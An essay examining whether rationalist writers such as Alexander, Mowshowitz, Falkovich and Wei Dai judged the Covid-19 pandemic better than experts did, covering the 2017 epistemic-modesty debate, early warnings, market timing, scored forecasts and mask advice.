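# Covid-19 as a test of rationalist and expert judgment

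## The claim, and the case against deferring to experts

The rationalists are a loose community of people who study how to reason and forecast better. Much of their discussion takes place on LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, and on blogs such as Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex. The community overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and has its own forum. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several of these writers argued that people in their circle had seen the danger in early 2020, while health agencies and newspapers were still reassuring the public. Some concluded that people should rely less on expert consensus in general, including on the risks of advanced AI.

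That conclusion concerns deference, adopting experts' view because they hold it, without judging the arguments oneself. Most people have to defer on most technical questions. It is harder to say when a well-informed outsider may stop deferring, and rationalists and effective altruists were arguing about this before the virus existed.

### The dispute of 2017

Gregory Lewis, who then researched catastrophic biological risks, defended a strong form of deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). Epistemic modesty means normally giving your own view little more weight than that of any equally informed person, and following expert consensus. Lewis began with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally clever and have the same evidence about whether a tree is an oak. Adam puts the probability at 80%, Beatrice at 40%. A bystander who knows only this should say 60%, because nothing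 favours either of them. Adam and Beatrice know the same thing about themselves, so they should say 60% too. If Adam moves back towards 80% because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he counts the leaves twice, since they already went into his 80%.

The case for deferring is stronger with experts. Lewis compared the layman's judgment to a sundial and the specialist's to an atomic clock, since someone who can read the clock learns nothing more from the sundial. He thought people could still think for themselves and publish how the evidence looked to them, as long as they kept that separate from what they believed all things considered. In his view, the best of the well-known contrarians were like venture capitalists, right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. This matters for Covid because it implies that a contrarian community will have some spectacular successes,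 and that one success does not refute modesty.

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* came out within days of Lewis's essay, at a time when others were also considering the topic. *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post partly inspired by the book, makes points very similar to Lewis's, but its author found Lewis's essay only after finishing the post.

Yudkowsky's main argument against modesty was about incentives. He started from the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that market prices already reflect public information, so nobody can reliably use that information to beat the market. Share prices deserve trust because anyone who spots an error can profit by correcting it. But the governors of the Bank of Japan, which Yudkowsky believed was creating too little money, earn no bonus when the economy grows, and an outsider who sees their mistake can neither fix it nor profit from it. Such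 a mistake can last for years, so a reader of economics blogs may reasonably conclude that the bloggers are right and the Bank is wrong. The Bank later changed course, and Yudkowsky reported real growth of 2.3% straight afterwards. He called the example cherry-picked and noted that Nobel laureates had made the same criticism, which makes it a poor example of an amateur outdoing the profession.

The book did not encourage readers to distrust experts in general. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warned that a sloppy thinker will find a broken institution wherever he looks for one. He also thought outsiders were least likely to beat the prices in heavily traded markets, so the forum user Wei Dai's bet in February 2020 that shares would fall was bolder than anything the book recommended.

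Lewis also answered the argument from incentives. A critic must show not only that experts are biased, but also that he is better placed than they are. Much of the later dispute about Covid is about whether any critic showed this second thing.

### Four claims about Covid

"The rationalists got Covid right" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

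The boldest claim is that rationalists predicted the pandemic earlier than others. Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist with many friends among the rationalists, wrote in a comment on his own blog on 30 March 2020 that the people mocked as arrogant "techbros" were heavily overrepresented among those who had been clearest about the virus from the beginning. He argued that the habits that drew the mockery, such as refusing to defer to authorities in other fields, had made them right. Yarrow Bouchard, in *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early*, calls this story a complete myth and points out that shops in several North American cities had sold out of masks in January, well before the oldest post that LessWrong files under Covid-19. Only dated texts, such as Jacob Falkovich's essay "Seeing the Smoke", can settle whether the rationalists were earlier.

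Alexander rejected the boast about prediction and replaced it with another. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (14 April 2020), he pointed out that the best forecasting institutions had missed the pandemic too. On 20 February the superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. (One such miss is weak evidence about their calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often events happen, since things with a 3% chance sometimes happen.) Share prices were also at a record high that February. Alexander gave himself a B-minus and concluded that foreseeing the scale of the outbreak in mid-February had been really hard.

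In his view, officials and journalists were wrong to act as though a small probability were zero until they had proof, and a reporter who privately thought the chance of catastrophe was 10% should have made that the headline.

Suppose a month's supplies cost a household $300, counting both money and bother, and that having them in a serious pandemic spares it harm it would pay $10,000 to avoid. At a 10% chance of a pandemic, the expected benefit is 0.10 × $10,000 = $1,000, more than three times the cost. Buying makes sense at any probability above 300/10,000, or 3%. A household that buys whenever the chance is 10% will waste its money nine times out of ten and still come out ahead, because ten purchases cost $3,000 and the supplies prevent $10,000 of harm in the one real pandemic.

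That is why Alexander did not fault the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci for a false alarm. In 2014 she had warned about Ebola and quoted an official projection of a million cases; there were about 30,000. In February 2020 she urged people to prepare for the coronavirus. He thought both warnings were sound. He said the same of the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible, and who then told readers to stock up. Alexander had met Piper through a forum on probabilistic reasoning, and he thought this was no coincidence. He argued that members of the rationalist community estimated the odds no better than epidemiologists did but responded to them better. He gave no figures to show that the two groups' estimates were equally good, because hardly anyone in either group had published a probability.

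The arithmetic also gets harder for bigger decisions. Suppose, again only for illustration, that early restrictions cost a country $100 billion and an uncontrolled pandemic $5 trillion. At a 10% chance of such a pandemic, restrictions that avert half the damage are worth $250 billion, more than they cost. If they avert only a tenth, they are worth $50 billion, less than they cost. A family can follow Alexander's reasoning and buy rice without consulting epidemiologists, but a government deciding whether to close schools needs them to judge how much damage the restrictions would avert.

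A third claim, about honesty, comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose regular pandemic updates were widely read on LessWrong. He held that health authorities choose their statements for their effect or to avoid blame, and that people should not read them as reports of what the speaker believes. Mowshowitz (2020) set this out in *Covid-19* on 31 May, under a heading that called most governments "lying liars". By late August he had another example, an announcement by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that people exposed to an infected person did not necessarily need a test. He first wondered whether the agency was misleading the public to save scarce tests, as he thought it had done with masks, and then learned that the change had come under pressure from the White House.

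Some of the sharpest objections came from readers on LessWrong. One thought the May post's claim that governments cannot plan was plainly false, and trusted the rest of the post less because of it. Another, who found Mowshowitz mostly sensible, complained that the post gave conclusions without the reasoning and would convince only those who already trusted him. When a reader defended Europe's record, Mowshowitz agreed that some European countries had done tolerably once Italy's outbreak showed what was coming, but he did not agree that they had told their public the truth.

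Alexander looked for evidence that health officials had lied about masks, the best-known example, and did not find it. The CDC had advised the public against masks for a decade, including during earlier outbreaks when there was no shortage. He blamed doctors' habit of treating "not proven in good trials" as "does not work", which a joke article of 2003 mocked by observing that nobody had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, came closer to Mowshowitz's view. He wrote in *Public Health’s Single Biggest COVID-19 Risk Communication Failure*, of August 2020, that officials who kept saying "the risk is low" were technically right, since few people near them yet had the disease, but that risk is about the future, and no health official would call the risk of flu low in October. Sandman is an expert, and he had spoken out months earlier. Piper's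 article of 6 February, which Alexander held up as a model, quoted his advice to stop deriding people's fears.

Alexander later offered a milder version of Mowshowitz's account. In *WebMD, And The Tragedy Of Legible Expertise* (2021) he wrote that a blogger only has to be right, while a director of the CDC has to be right and also keep her job. He imagined a director who reads that the virus probably spreads through the air, hears from a senator whose state would suffer if she said so, and announces that the evidence needs further review. The example shows how this could happen but is not evidence that it did. If his account is roughly correct, the experts know their subject, and an outsider does best to read their papers and give less weight to their press releases.

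The fourth claim is that individual judgment can be better than institutional judgment. Aaronson made this claim on 31 March, saying he would rather trust one medical expert who seemed honest and whose logic he could follow than an organisation of a thousand experts exposed to political pressure.

### Aaronson and Barak

Aaronson's *On “armchair epidemiology”* is an apology. On 4 February a friend asked him about the virus, and within two minutes he replied that ordinary flu was a much greater risk for now, though the outbreak was worth watching. By the end of March both her parents had Covid-19. He listed several people he should have listened to, who had been worried early, including Bill Gates, the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky and the physician Nicholas Christakis.

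Many readers took this as an attack on expertise, and the next day he added a correction. He said he had lost faith in official pronouncements and in bodies such as the CDC, but had gained faith in his ability to recognise a careful person, who might as easily be a virologist as a rationalist. He told one commenter that many medical experts had been "extremely right extremely early on", and named Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, and the scientist Michael Lin. Almost none of these experts had held power in the agencies that mattered.

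Another commenter, David Karger, asked how many people who seemed unreliable had been wrong this time, since in any large group of guessers somebody will be right. Aaronson replied that contrarians who were wrong about Covid should lose credit, and those who were right for the right reasons should gain a great deal. The rule is fair, but nobody in the exchange counted how many had been right or wrong.

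Boaz Barak, also a theoretical computer scientist, answered on his own blog. He could judge a claimed proof in his own field, and he had often watched clever outsiders fall for bad ones. He assumed he would be fooled just as easily in epidemiology, by an argument that skipped over what any specialist would notice. He thought laymen could still help by spreading experts' work, as the journalist Helen Branswell had done since 4 January, but should be wary of any amateur who claimed to see what all the experts had missed.

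He also disputed the history. Specialists had described the danger of a new respiratory virus in 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, more than a month before the US president stopped playing the outbreak down. The federal government did not follow its 69-page plan for such an event. Barak concluded that politicians had failed to act on the experts' warnings.

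In April Barak compared the Twitter posts of Imperial College London's infectious-disease institute with Hanson's. By 25 January Imperial had estimated that each case was infecting 2.6 other people. Hanson saw early in February that the virus would spread widely, but Barak found nothing in his posts up to 13 February that a reader could not have learned from experts. The next day Hanson proposed deliberately infecting volunteers. Barak had meant to compare several people but settled for one on each side, so the comparison is only an illustration. His commenters gave counterexamples, such as the head of a leading Milan hospital laboratory, who on 22 February called the virus slightly more dangerous than flu. Other Italian experts had criticised her for it.

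One commenter argued that a family in February did not need a good model of the virus, only a way to avoid the worst case. Barak agreed, and said he did not count people who stocked up and stayed at home as armchair epidemiologists. So he did not dispute Alexander's advice as it applied to households.

He and Aaronson still disagreed about whether a layman can pick out the right person to trust in an unfamiliar field. Alexander's 2021 essay partly supports each side. Alexander believed that Mowshowitz gave better advice than the CDC, and that he could tell because he had known Mowshowitz for ten years. But someone else will be just as sure of a friend who says the virus is fake, and Alexander thought the experts look pretty good compared with the typical person who rejects their advice. Alexander's household had locked down two weeks before the official order, while most of its members' workplaces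 stayed open until the order came.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument from Covid to less deference needs five premises.

1. Rationalist writers recognised the danger, or acted on it, earlier than a fair comparison group: epidemiologists, agencies, newspapers, or people of similar education and means. The dated warnings of January to March 2020 test this.
2. They did so by reasoning better, and not by luck or by repeating experts who were already worried. The same warnings bear on this, if one checks what their authors had been reading.
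3. The advantage lasted. Their forecasts and advice through 2020 and 2021 held up against those of the professionals, a comparison that has to include the mistakes Lewis saw in amateur epidemiology in 2020.
4. An outsider could have told beforehand which individuals to trust. The record of 2020 and 2021 tests this too, because by then readers had chosen their guides.
5. Whatever misled the health authorities also misleads experts in other fields. Arguments that carry the lesson of Covid over to AI depend on this.

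Therefore, one should defer less to expert consensus, in those fields as well as in public health.

Lewis could accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion, since he expected contrarians to be right occasionally. Alexander's argument depends only on the part of the first premise about acting. Mowshowitz's charge against the authorities could be entirely true without establishing the third premise, because a reader who has caught an agency misleading the public still has to find someone who knows better.

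## Who warned first, January to March 2020

### The first warnings

On 26 January 2020 Matthew Barnett wrote on the EA Forum that the outbreak in Wuhan had more than a 2% chance of killing over 50 million people within a year. He admitted that this would sound alarmist, but a 2% chance of 50 million deaths amounts to one million expected deaths. He urged effective altruists to prepare and to warn the people most at risk. In the later debates nobody produced an earlier warning of this kind from either forum. Travis Fisher had made an alarming forecast two days before Barnett's post on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores volunteers' probability forecasts.

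Barnett later recalled that he had kept quiet for a while because hardly anyone on a respectable forum was predicting anything big. Two friends persuaded him, in the spirit of *Inadequate Equilibria*, that most people had no model of the outbreak at all, so their calm wasn't evidence either way. He also came to think that people were using the outside view (judging a case by how similar cases usually turned out) as an excuse for never predicting anything strange. Some of his readers were unconvinced. One offered an even bet that confirmed deaths would not pass 10,000 by the end of 2020, found a taker on 30 January, and within days thought a loss was more likely than a win.

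Several specialists gave a similar warning on the day Barnett posted. Helen Branswell reported it for the medical news site STAT, and Scientific American (2020) republished her article as *Experts Warn of Possible Sustained Global Spread of New Coronavirus*. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London said the world had to plan for containment to fail. Trevor Bedford, a computational biologist in Seattle, expected a pandemic unless China stopped the virus soon, but said nobody could yet know how severe it would be. Barnett's post added a probability, a death toll and advice for individuals.

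A few specialists warned earlier than any of them. KFF Health News reported in *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus… Until It Was Too Late* that on 7 January Daniel Lucey, an infectious-disease physician at Georgetown University, was calling the pneumonia "Disease X", the WHO's name for an unknown germ that could cause a devastating epidemic. Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins began blogging about the virus on 20 January and was sure nobody could contain it.

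The same report mostly covers experts who underestimated the virus. On 24 January William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, called the risk to Americans "trivial" compared with flu. On 18 February the medical journal *JAMA* released a podcast whose title ranked flu as the more serious problem in the United States. As late as 2 March Paul Offit, who had led a vaccine's development, said he could not imagine the virus doing a tenth of the damage of a normal flu year. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease specialist, defended colleagues who had expected a repeat of SARS, the coronavirus that died out in 2004. He thought their guess was reasonable given the information available in January.

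So a layman who wanted to defer to an expert that month had to choose between Lucey and Schaffner. Newspaper readers also saw experts disagree. On 2 February the *New York Times* reported that many leading specialists now expected a pandemic (McNeil 2020, *Wuhan coronavirus looks increasingly like a pandemic, experts say*). Fauci told the newspaper that a pandemic was almost certain, but that he did not know whether it would be catastrophic. Peter Piot, director of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, pointed out that even 1% mortality would mean 10,000 deaths per million people. But Michael Ryan of the WHO still saw evidence that containment could work, and Schaffner thought the virus was unlikely to spread widely in countries with alert health systems.

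By 20 February, LessWrong users had written only about five posts on the virus: a thread for "preppers", notes on washing hands, a question about lasting disability in survivors, an appeal for forecasts on Metaculus, and a post on making sense of the statistics.

The CDC changed its tone at a briefing on 25 February, when the head of its respiratory-disease centre said the question was no longer whether the virus would spread in American communities but when (transcript in CDC 2020). She had told her children that the family should prepare for significant disruption, and had asked their school superintendent about plans for closures. The country then had 14 confirmed cases, not counting people the government had flown home. San Francisco declared an emergency the same day, before any resident had tested positive, though the city's notice, *Mayor London Breed declares local emergency to prepare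 for coronavirus* (2020), still described the risk to most residents as low. Canada's health minister advised people on 26 February to store food and medicine. Jacob Falkovich published "Seeing the Smoke" on his blog on 27 February and on LessWrong the next day. After that, LessWrong users wrote four or five posts a day about the virus.

### When the market fell

Much of the later argument compares LessWrong with the stock market, but participants disagreed about when share prices started to fall. One dated the peak to 9 February, another dated the start of the crash to 20 February, and a third chose 24 February.

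The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at a record 3,386 on 19 February, according to *29 Days Later* (2020) by its publisher, S&P Dow Jones Indices, so the date of 9 February is wrong. On 20 February the index fell only 0.4% (Associated Press, 2020), and nobody at the time could have recognised this as the start of a crash. The first big drops were 3.4% on Monday 24 February and 3% the next day (Sherman, *Why the stock market lost another 3% today*, 2020). By the close on 27 February the index was 12% below its record, and a month after the peak it was at 2,409.

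### "Seeing the Smoke"

In *Seeing the Smoke*, Falkovich (2020) tried to explain why people who already had the facts about the virus were doing nothing. He gave almost no facts about it himself and said that he would not try to. He started from a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. Most people who were alone left quickly, but when two others sat there looking unconcerned, almost everyone stayed, even when the smoke was thick enough to block their view.

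Falkovich thought the same was happening with the virus. In his view, journalists would miss the story of the decade to avoid looking alarmist, and traders would lose billions to avoid looking odd. People also misjudge exponential growth. He reported that cases outside China were doubling every five days, a rate at which 100 cases become 6,400 in a month. A month's dry food and disinfectant cost about $100, yet most people he spoke to would not buy them. He offered to be the person who gets up first and gave his readers "permission" to prepare. He himself had sold a tenth of his shares and bought respirators and beans after Yudkowsky asked on 17 February how markets should react to a looming pandemic. He credited rationality with teaching the skill of acting first, and said events would show whether he was right.

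The essay persuaded some readers. One in Australia had assumed there was no need to worry while the markets were calm, and began stocking up the day it came out. On LessWrong, the moderator Raemon promoted it to the front page and said his main lesson from it was that people had social permission to worry. Other users thought people should have less permission to worry, because they expected the panic to do more harm than the disease.

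A reader of Falkovich's blog raised a better objection. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, subjects with just one ally in the room were much more willing to contradict the group. A rationalist in February 2020 had hundreds of allies online, so preparing early may have been conformity to a different group rather than a sign of unusual independence. If so, the community still helped its members, but more by giving them allies than by training their judgment.

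### Three attempts to check the record

In April 2020 a LessWrong user counted posts to judge whether the site had been a good alarm bell. The user found six up to 20 February, including Barnett's on the EA Forum, then roughly one a day until a jump after 27 February took the total to nearly 200. The user dated the start of the stock market crash to 20 February and concluded that LessWrong had lagged the market by about a week. The lag is only three days if measured from the first large fall, on 24 February. Some commenters thought the comparison was too harsh, because keeping pace with professional investors is no disgrace and the typical member of the public had done much worse. Another said that lunch with Chinese-American colleagues would have warned readers about as well as the site had.

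About two years later, a user called DirectedEvolution went through the *New York Times* week by week for articles that mentioned the virus, to test whether Falkovich had been ahead of the press. DirectedEvolution judged that only two of the 85 articles from the first week of February, about 2%, gave readers what they needed to foresee a pandemic. Most of the rest were human-interest stories and local case counts. In the second week, a psychologist told readers in an opinion piece to trust the experts and not to try to think harder. DirectedEvolution replied that this was useless advice while the paper was quoting experts who contradicted each other. Between 23 and 27 February the paper ran 108 articles, and many now said plainly that a pandemic was coming. DirectedEvolution concluded that Falkovich had been roughly in step with the *Times*, and that his essay mattered mainly as a message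 to his own group. The 2% figure is rough, because one person sorted the articles and already knew that a pandemic had followed. But it explains how the paper could print the warning on 2 February and leave most of its readers unalarmed.

Yarrow Bouchard's *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early*, written more than four years after the events, compared the site's posts with polls, official statements and reports of empty shelves. Bouchard noted that the site's most prominent warning came three days after warnings from the CDC and San Francisco. On 25 February someone on LessWrong asked when the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops for the community, should cancel its events. The top answer relied on CDC guidance and advised waiting until the virus was spreading in the United States and officials were announcing measures such as school closures. Bouchard also asked for a control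 group. LessWrong's users are unusually educated, so they should be compared with equally bright people who have never read the site, such as computer-science students at Berkeley, but nobody has done this. In the discussion Bouchard conceded that the evidence was too loose to show that LessWrong had been behind, and claimed only that nobody had shown it to be ahead.

### What the critics may have missed

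All three checks relied on published text, but much of the early activity left no published record. One LessWrong user stocked up early and discussed with friends what their shared houses should do, but never posted a warning, assuming that others could draw the same conclusion from the same public facts. Falkovich wrote that by early February several rationalists in Silicon Valley were making preparations and cancelling large gatherings, which is plausible but hard to verify now. The user who had counted the posts answered that people who saw the danger and kept quiet were no use to anyone who relied on the site. That is a fair criticism of LessWrong as a source of warnings, but it does not refute the claim that individual rationalists acted early.

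Another reply was that Bouchard had picked alarming reports out of a press that was mostly calm. This has some merit. Around 31 January the *New York Times* also ran an explainer saying that the risk outside China was very low and that flu was the more immediate threat. The Liberian newspaper The New Dawn reprinted it as *The Coronavirus* (2020). The commenter who made the complaint had expressed worry in writing on 27 January, and readily agreed that officials and the public in Taiwan had done better than the rationalists, but did not believe that Western officials had.

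Bouchard's strongest evidence was a Morning Consult poll of 24–26 January, in which 37% of Americans said they were very concerned about the virus spreading in their country. The same critic found this more persuasive than the rest, but pointed out that surprisingly many respondents had also said they were worried about Ebola and Zika, though fewer than about the new virus. Other polls add to the doubt. A week later, only 15% said in a Marist poll that they were very concerned about its spread in the United States, according to MarketWatch's *A majority of Americans view the coronavirus as ‘a real threat’* (2020). In mid-March, with the country under a national emergency, a HuffPost and YouGov poll found 35% very concerned. If the January and March figures measured the same thing, American alarm did not rise during the weeks when schools closed. More likely, the answers depend on the pollster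 and the wording, and people can easily say they are worried without acting on it. The January mask shortages are better evidence of early concern because buyers had to spend money, although a small minority of buyers can empty a shop.

One defence of the rationalists is that Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, credited rationalist writers with convincing him that Britain had to change its coronavirus policy. On this argument, he would not have needed them if the danger had been obvious to everyone. Bouchard doubted Cummings's reliability and thought mainstream experts were a likelier influence than bloggers, pointing to a public letter of 14 March in which 229 scientists demanded tougher measures. The government advised against non-essential contact two days later and announced a lockdown on 23 March. But the BBC had noted that the signatories included no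 leading expert on the spread of disease, so they too were outsiders correcting the government's specialists. Gregory Lewis, who knew the field, thought those specialists had been weeks ahead of the effective altruists in weighing the relevant considerations, though he also said that many effective altruists had recognised the threat well before most other people.

Cummings got whatever he learned, early or late, from the writers he happened to read. A commenter compared this to Kim Kardashian persuading President Trump to pardon a prisoner, which showed that she had access to him, not that she understood criminal justice especially well. The episode is decent evidence that rationalist writing was useful to someone in power, but it provides little evidence about whether its writers were the first to warn.

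### Wei Dai's bet

Wei Dai reported in the LessWrong discussion *Open & Welcome Thread—February 2020* (2020) that he had bought put options on the S&P 500 around 10 February, before the index reached its record.

A put option is a bet that a price will fall. Dai's options had a strike price of 3,000 and expired on 17 April. If the index stood at 2,700 that day, each option would pay the 300-point difference. If it stood at 3,000 or above, they would pay nothing and he would lose his whole stake. The index had to fall more than 11% from its record close before the options would pay anything at expiry. He could also sell them earlier, at a price that would rise if shares fell or if traders began to expect larger swings.

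At first the market kept climbing, which puzzled Dai, and his options lost 40% of their value. Then the index fell below 3,000 on 27 February (Schaeffer's Investment Research, *Dow Logs Worst Day Ever on Coronavirus Headwinds*, 2020), and soon the options were up 700%. At their highest reported point they were up 2,600%, and a second set, which needed a deeper fall to pay out, was up 5,200%. Dai held on too long because he had been following the epidemiology and underestimated how quickly the government and the central bank would prop up the economy. By his own account, he lost about 80% of his paper profits but still gained about ten times his stake.

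When his put options had gained 700%, Dai concluded that traders on 10 February had seen at most a one-in-eight chance of things becoming at least this bad. Suppose he had paid $100 for the options, which were now worth $800. If traders had put that chance at *p*, a fair price would have been at least *p* × $800, because the options would be worth $800 or more in those cases and never less than zero in the others. The options had sold for $100, so *p* was at most 100/800, or one in eight. Investors often pay extra for puts, as people do for insurance, in which case the traders' real estimate was even lower. Dai called this, at least for himself, the "final nail in the coffin" of the efficient-market hypothesis.

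The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what traders believed. They were wrong only if someone with public information should have put the chance above one in eight, which is much harder to establish. Even a worried, well-read user in the same thread, who complained that friends brushed the danger off, put the chance of more than 50 million deaths at only 10%, then cut it to 5%. This does not conflict with the traders' estimate, because markets can crash without 50 million deaths.

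The user who had counted LessWrong's posts in April came to defend the market's reaction. In *My stumble on COVID-19*, this user cited a day-by-day table of cases in which 21 February was the first day that at least three countries besides China each reported ten or more new ones. The crash began almost exactly then. On this reading, investors had been waiting for proof of sustained spread abroad, and earlier scares such as SARS and Ebola had given them good reason to wait. A commenter replied that prices should reflect a risk before it comes true, and that the VIX, a measure of the swings traders expect, had stayed flat until 20 February. The user answered that the VIX had risen from about 23 January, as new countries reported cases, but neither the user nor anyone else in the exchange could tell whether it had risen enough. The market's later course does not settle the question either.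 The S&P 500 passed its February record on 18 August (Choe, Veiga and Troise, 2020, *S&P 500 hits a new record, erasing last of pandemic losses*), but only after governments and central banks had promised trillions of dollars in support.

Dai listed reasons to attribute part of his gain to luck. Options had been unusually cheap when he bought, because traders had grown used to central banks rescuing the market, and he had not known this. A dispute between Russia and Saudi Arabia over oil production pushed shares down further. The CDC bungled its test kits and the Food and Drug Administration held up everyone else's, and he had predicted neither. He had also lived in China, and his father came from Wuhan. A commenter thought this background should not count as luck, since it gave Dai knowledge that most traders lacked.

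Dai also accepted that other people should find his bet less convincing than he did, because they heard about it only after it paid off. Suppose a hundred forum readers each buy a fairly priced ticket with a one in eight chance of returning eight times its cost. About twelve will win without any skill, and their stories are the ones that spread. Dai had less reason to worry about this than a stranger did, because he knew what he had bet and why. Most of his fellow rationalists had made no such bet. Falkovich recalled that when Yudkowsky asked his question about the markets on 17 February, most people agreed that prices ought to be falling, but most then decided to trust the market over their own judgment.

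## Forecasts and advice compared with the experts', 2020-21

By late March 2020 the danger of Covid-19 was widely recognized, and people wanted to know how many would die, whether masks helped and whose advice to follow. Rationalist writers and experts both answered such questions in public for more than a year.

### Scored forecasts

No study scored rationalists as a group. The nearest substitutes are Metaculus users and superforecasters. Some of them belong to the rationalist community or read its blogs, but many do not, and a good score for Metaculus is weak evidence of the judgment of a blogger who never forecasts there.

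In the largest comparison of experts with the public, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople in April 2020. Each person estimated four quantities for the end of the year. The table shows the median answers, with a separate column for laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. The outcomes are also estimates, except for the death count.

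| | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Every group greatly underestimated deaths, but the experts came closest on every question. The numerate laypeople's answers were consistent with one another, since 800,000 infections at 30 deaths per 1,000 make 24,000 deaths. But their estimates of infections and the fatality rate were wrong, probably because they did not know how many infections went undetected.

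For each question, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. A well-calibrated person would capture three outcomes out of four. The experts averaged 1.8, the numerate laypeople 0.7 and the whole lay sample 0.5. The experts were overconfident, and the laypeople were much more so.

Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media. Most were statisticians or modellers, and only 19 were epidemiologists. The experts answered without preparation and had nothing at stake, so the result may not hold for government advisers. Recchia and colleagues also did not think it held for practised forecasters, who might well do better than specialists with no training in forecasting.

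In a LessWrong answer from the same month, one user put the death rate among the infected at 0.5% to 1%, most probably 0.7%, or seven per 1,000. That is closer to the worldwide figure than the experts' median but further from the British one, and much closer to both than the laypeople's guesses. The user had started from published research and checked it against new surveys in Austria, Germany, Italy and New York, so the estimate shows skill at reading the experts' work rather than at outdoing them.

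Infectious-disease specialists forecast badly at first. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys of American infectious-disease modellers from February to May 2020. Forty-one modellers took part, about 19 in a typical week. In the first four surveys, their combined forecast of cases at the end of the week was on average about half the eventual number. In the first five, the typical modeller scored worse than a hypothetical "unskilled" forecaster who spread the probability evenly between the lowest and highest numbers any modeller gave.

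The worst miss was in predicting the number of American cases by 29 March. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts* reported that 18 modellers had predicted 20,000 on average about two weeks beforehand, and that the count reached 122,653. Only three of them had given an 80% range that included it. A Metaculus forecaster replied that the site's users had also been wrong by a factor of about six, largely because nobody foresaw how fast New York would expand its testing.

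The modellers did better on the larger question of how many Americans would die. In mid-March, when the country had fewer than 100 deaths, McAndrew and Reich averaged the modellers' probabilities and got a 46% chance of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of the year. The count on 31 December was about 337,000. A computer model that the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000. The averaged forecast was also more reliable than any single modeller's, which supports consulting a group of experts rather than the one who sounds most convincing.

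From April, Metaculus users answered some of the same questions. In early May their median forecast for American deaths in 2020 was 197,000, against the modellers' 256,000. The modellers were closer to the actual toll. Metaculus later scored the two groups on eight questions. The experts were slightly ahead in an early comparison, but Metaculus users were ahead in an update with more results. With so few questions, the order could easily reverse again.

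The superforecasters made a worse error in February, when they gave a 3% chance to an outcome that occurred within a month. But the modellers' guesses that month were also far too low.

Later studies compared people with computer models rather than amateurs with experts. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected weekly forecasts from 32 volunteers between October 2020 and March 2021. Their score penalised forecasts for missing the outcome and for giving needlessly wide ranges. For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd's penalty was 11% lower than that of a combination of models, but for deaths it was 26% higher. People could allow for a newly announced lockdown before it showed up in the data, whereas models can predict deaths from earlier cases because the delay between them is fairly regular. The crowd was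 badly overconfident about cases, since its 90% ranges included only 55% of the outcomes. More than half of the volunteers called themselves experts, so the crowd's better score for cases is little evidence that outsiders forecast well.

A British follow-up, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), scored experts and non-experts separately. It had 90 participants in the summer of 2021, including 21 self-described experts. The participants as a whole did about as well as the models. The experts did slightly better than the others on cases. On deaths two weeks ahead, they did better when errors were measured in number of deaths, but worse when errors were measured proportionally. Most people forecast only once, and the paper's authors supplied 22% of the forecasts, so small differences mean little.

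These studies suggest that an outsider who practised and followed the data could forecast the epidemic nearly as accurately as a specialist, at least over a few weeks. They do not support the idea that an intelligent outsider could generally do better than a specialist.

### Masks

Most of the advice people remember from 2020 was not given as a probability. The best-known case is masks. Alexander reviewed the evidence in "Face Masks: Much More Than You Wanted to Know" on 23 March 2020, when the CDC was telling healthy people not to wear masks and sick people to wear them to protect others. The WHO gave much the same advice. Alexander concluded that a mask would probably help somewhat in crowded places such as trains, but asked his readers not to buy any while hospitals were short of them. The CDC recommended cloth coverings for the general public on 3 April. The WHO waited until 5 June to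 advise governments to encourage masks where people could not keep their distance.

So Alexander was ahead of both agencies, but the Czech government had already made masks compulsory on 19 March. Campaigners there were arguing that people protect each other by wearing masks, an argument that later persuaded many others. The CDC's advice to the sick was also based on the idea that masks protect other people. If people can spread the virus before they feel ill, that is a reason for everyone to wear one.

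Later trials found smaller benefits than many enthusiasts had expected. In a Danish trial of about 6,000 people in the spring of 2020, 1.8% of those advised to wear surgical masks caught the virus within a month, compared with 2.1% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. That trial measured only whether masks protect the wearer. A much larger trial in Bangladesh promoted masks in whole villages. This raised proper use from 13% to 42% and cut confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. The benefit was clearer for surgical masks than for cloth ones. In 2023 a review by Cochrane, which pools medical trials, found that promoting masks made little or no difference to respiratory infections. Cochrane's editor-in-chief later warned that the result was inconclusive and did not show that masks fail.

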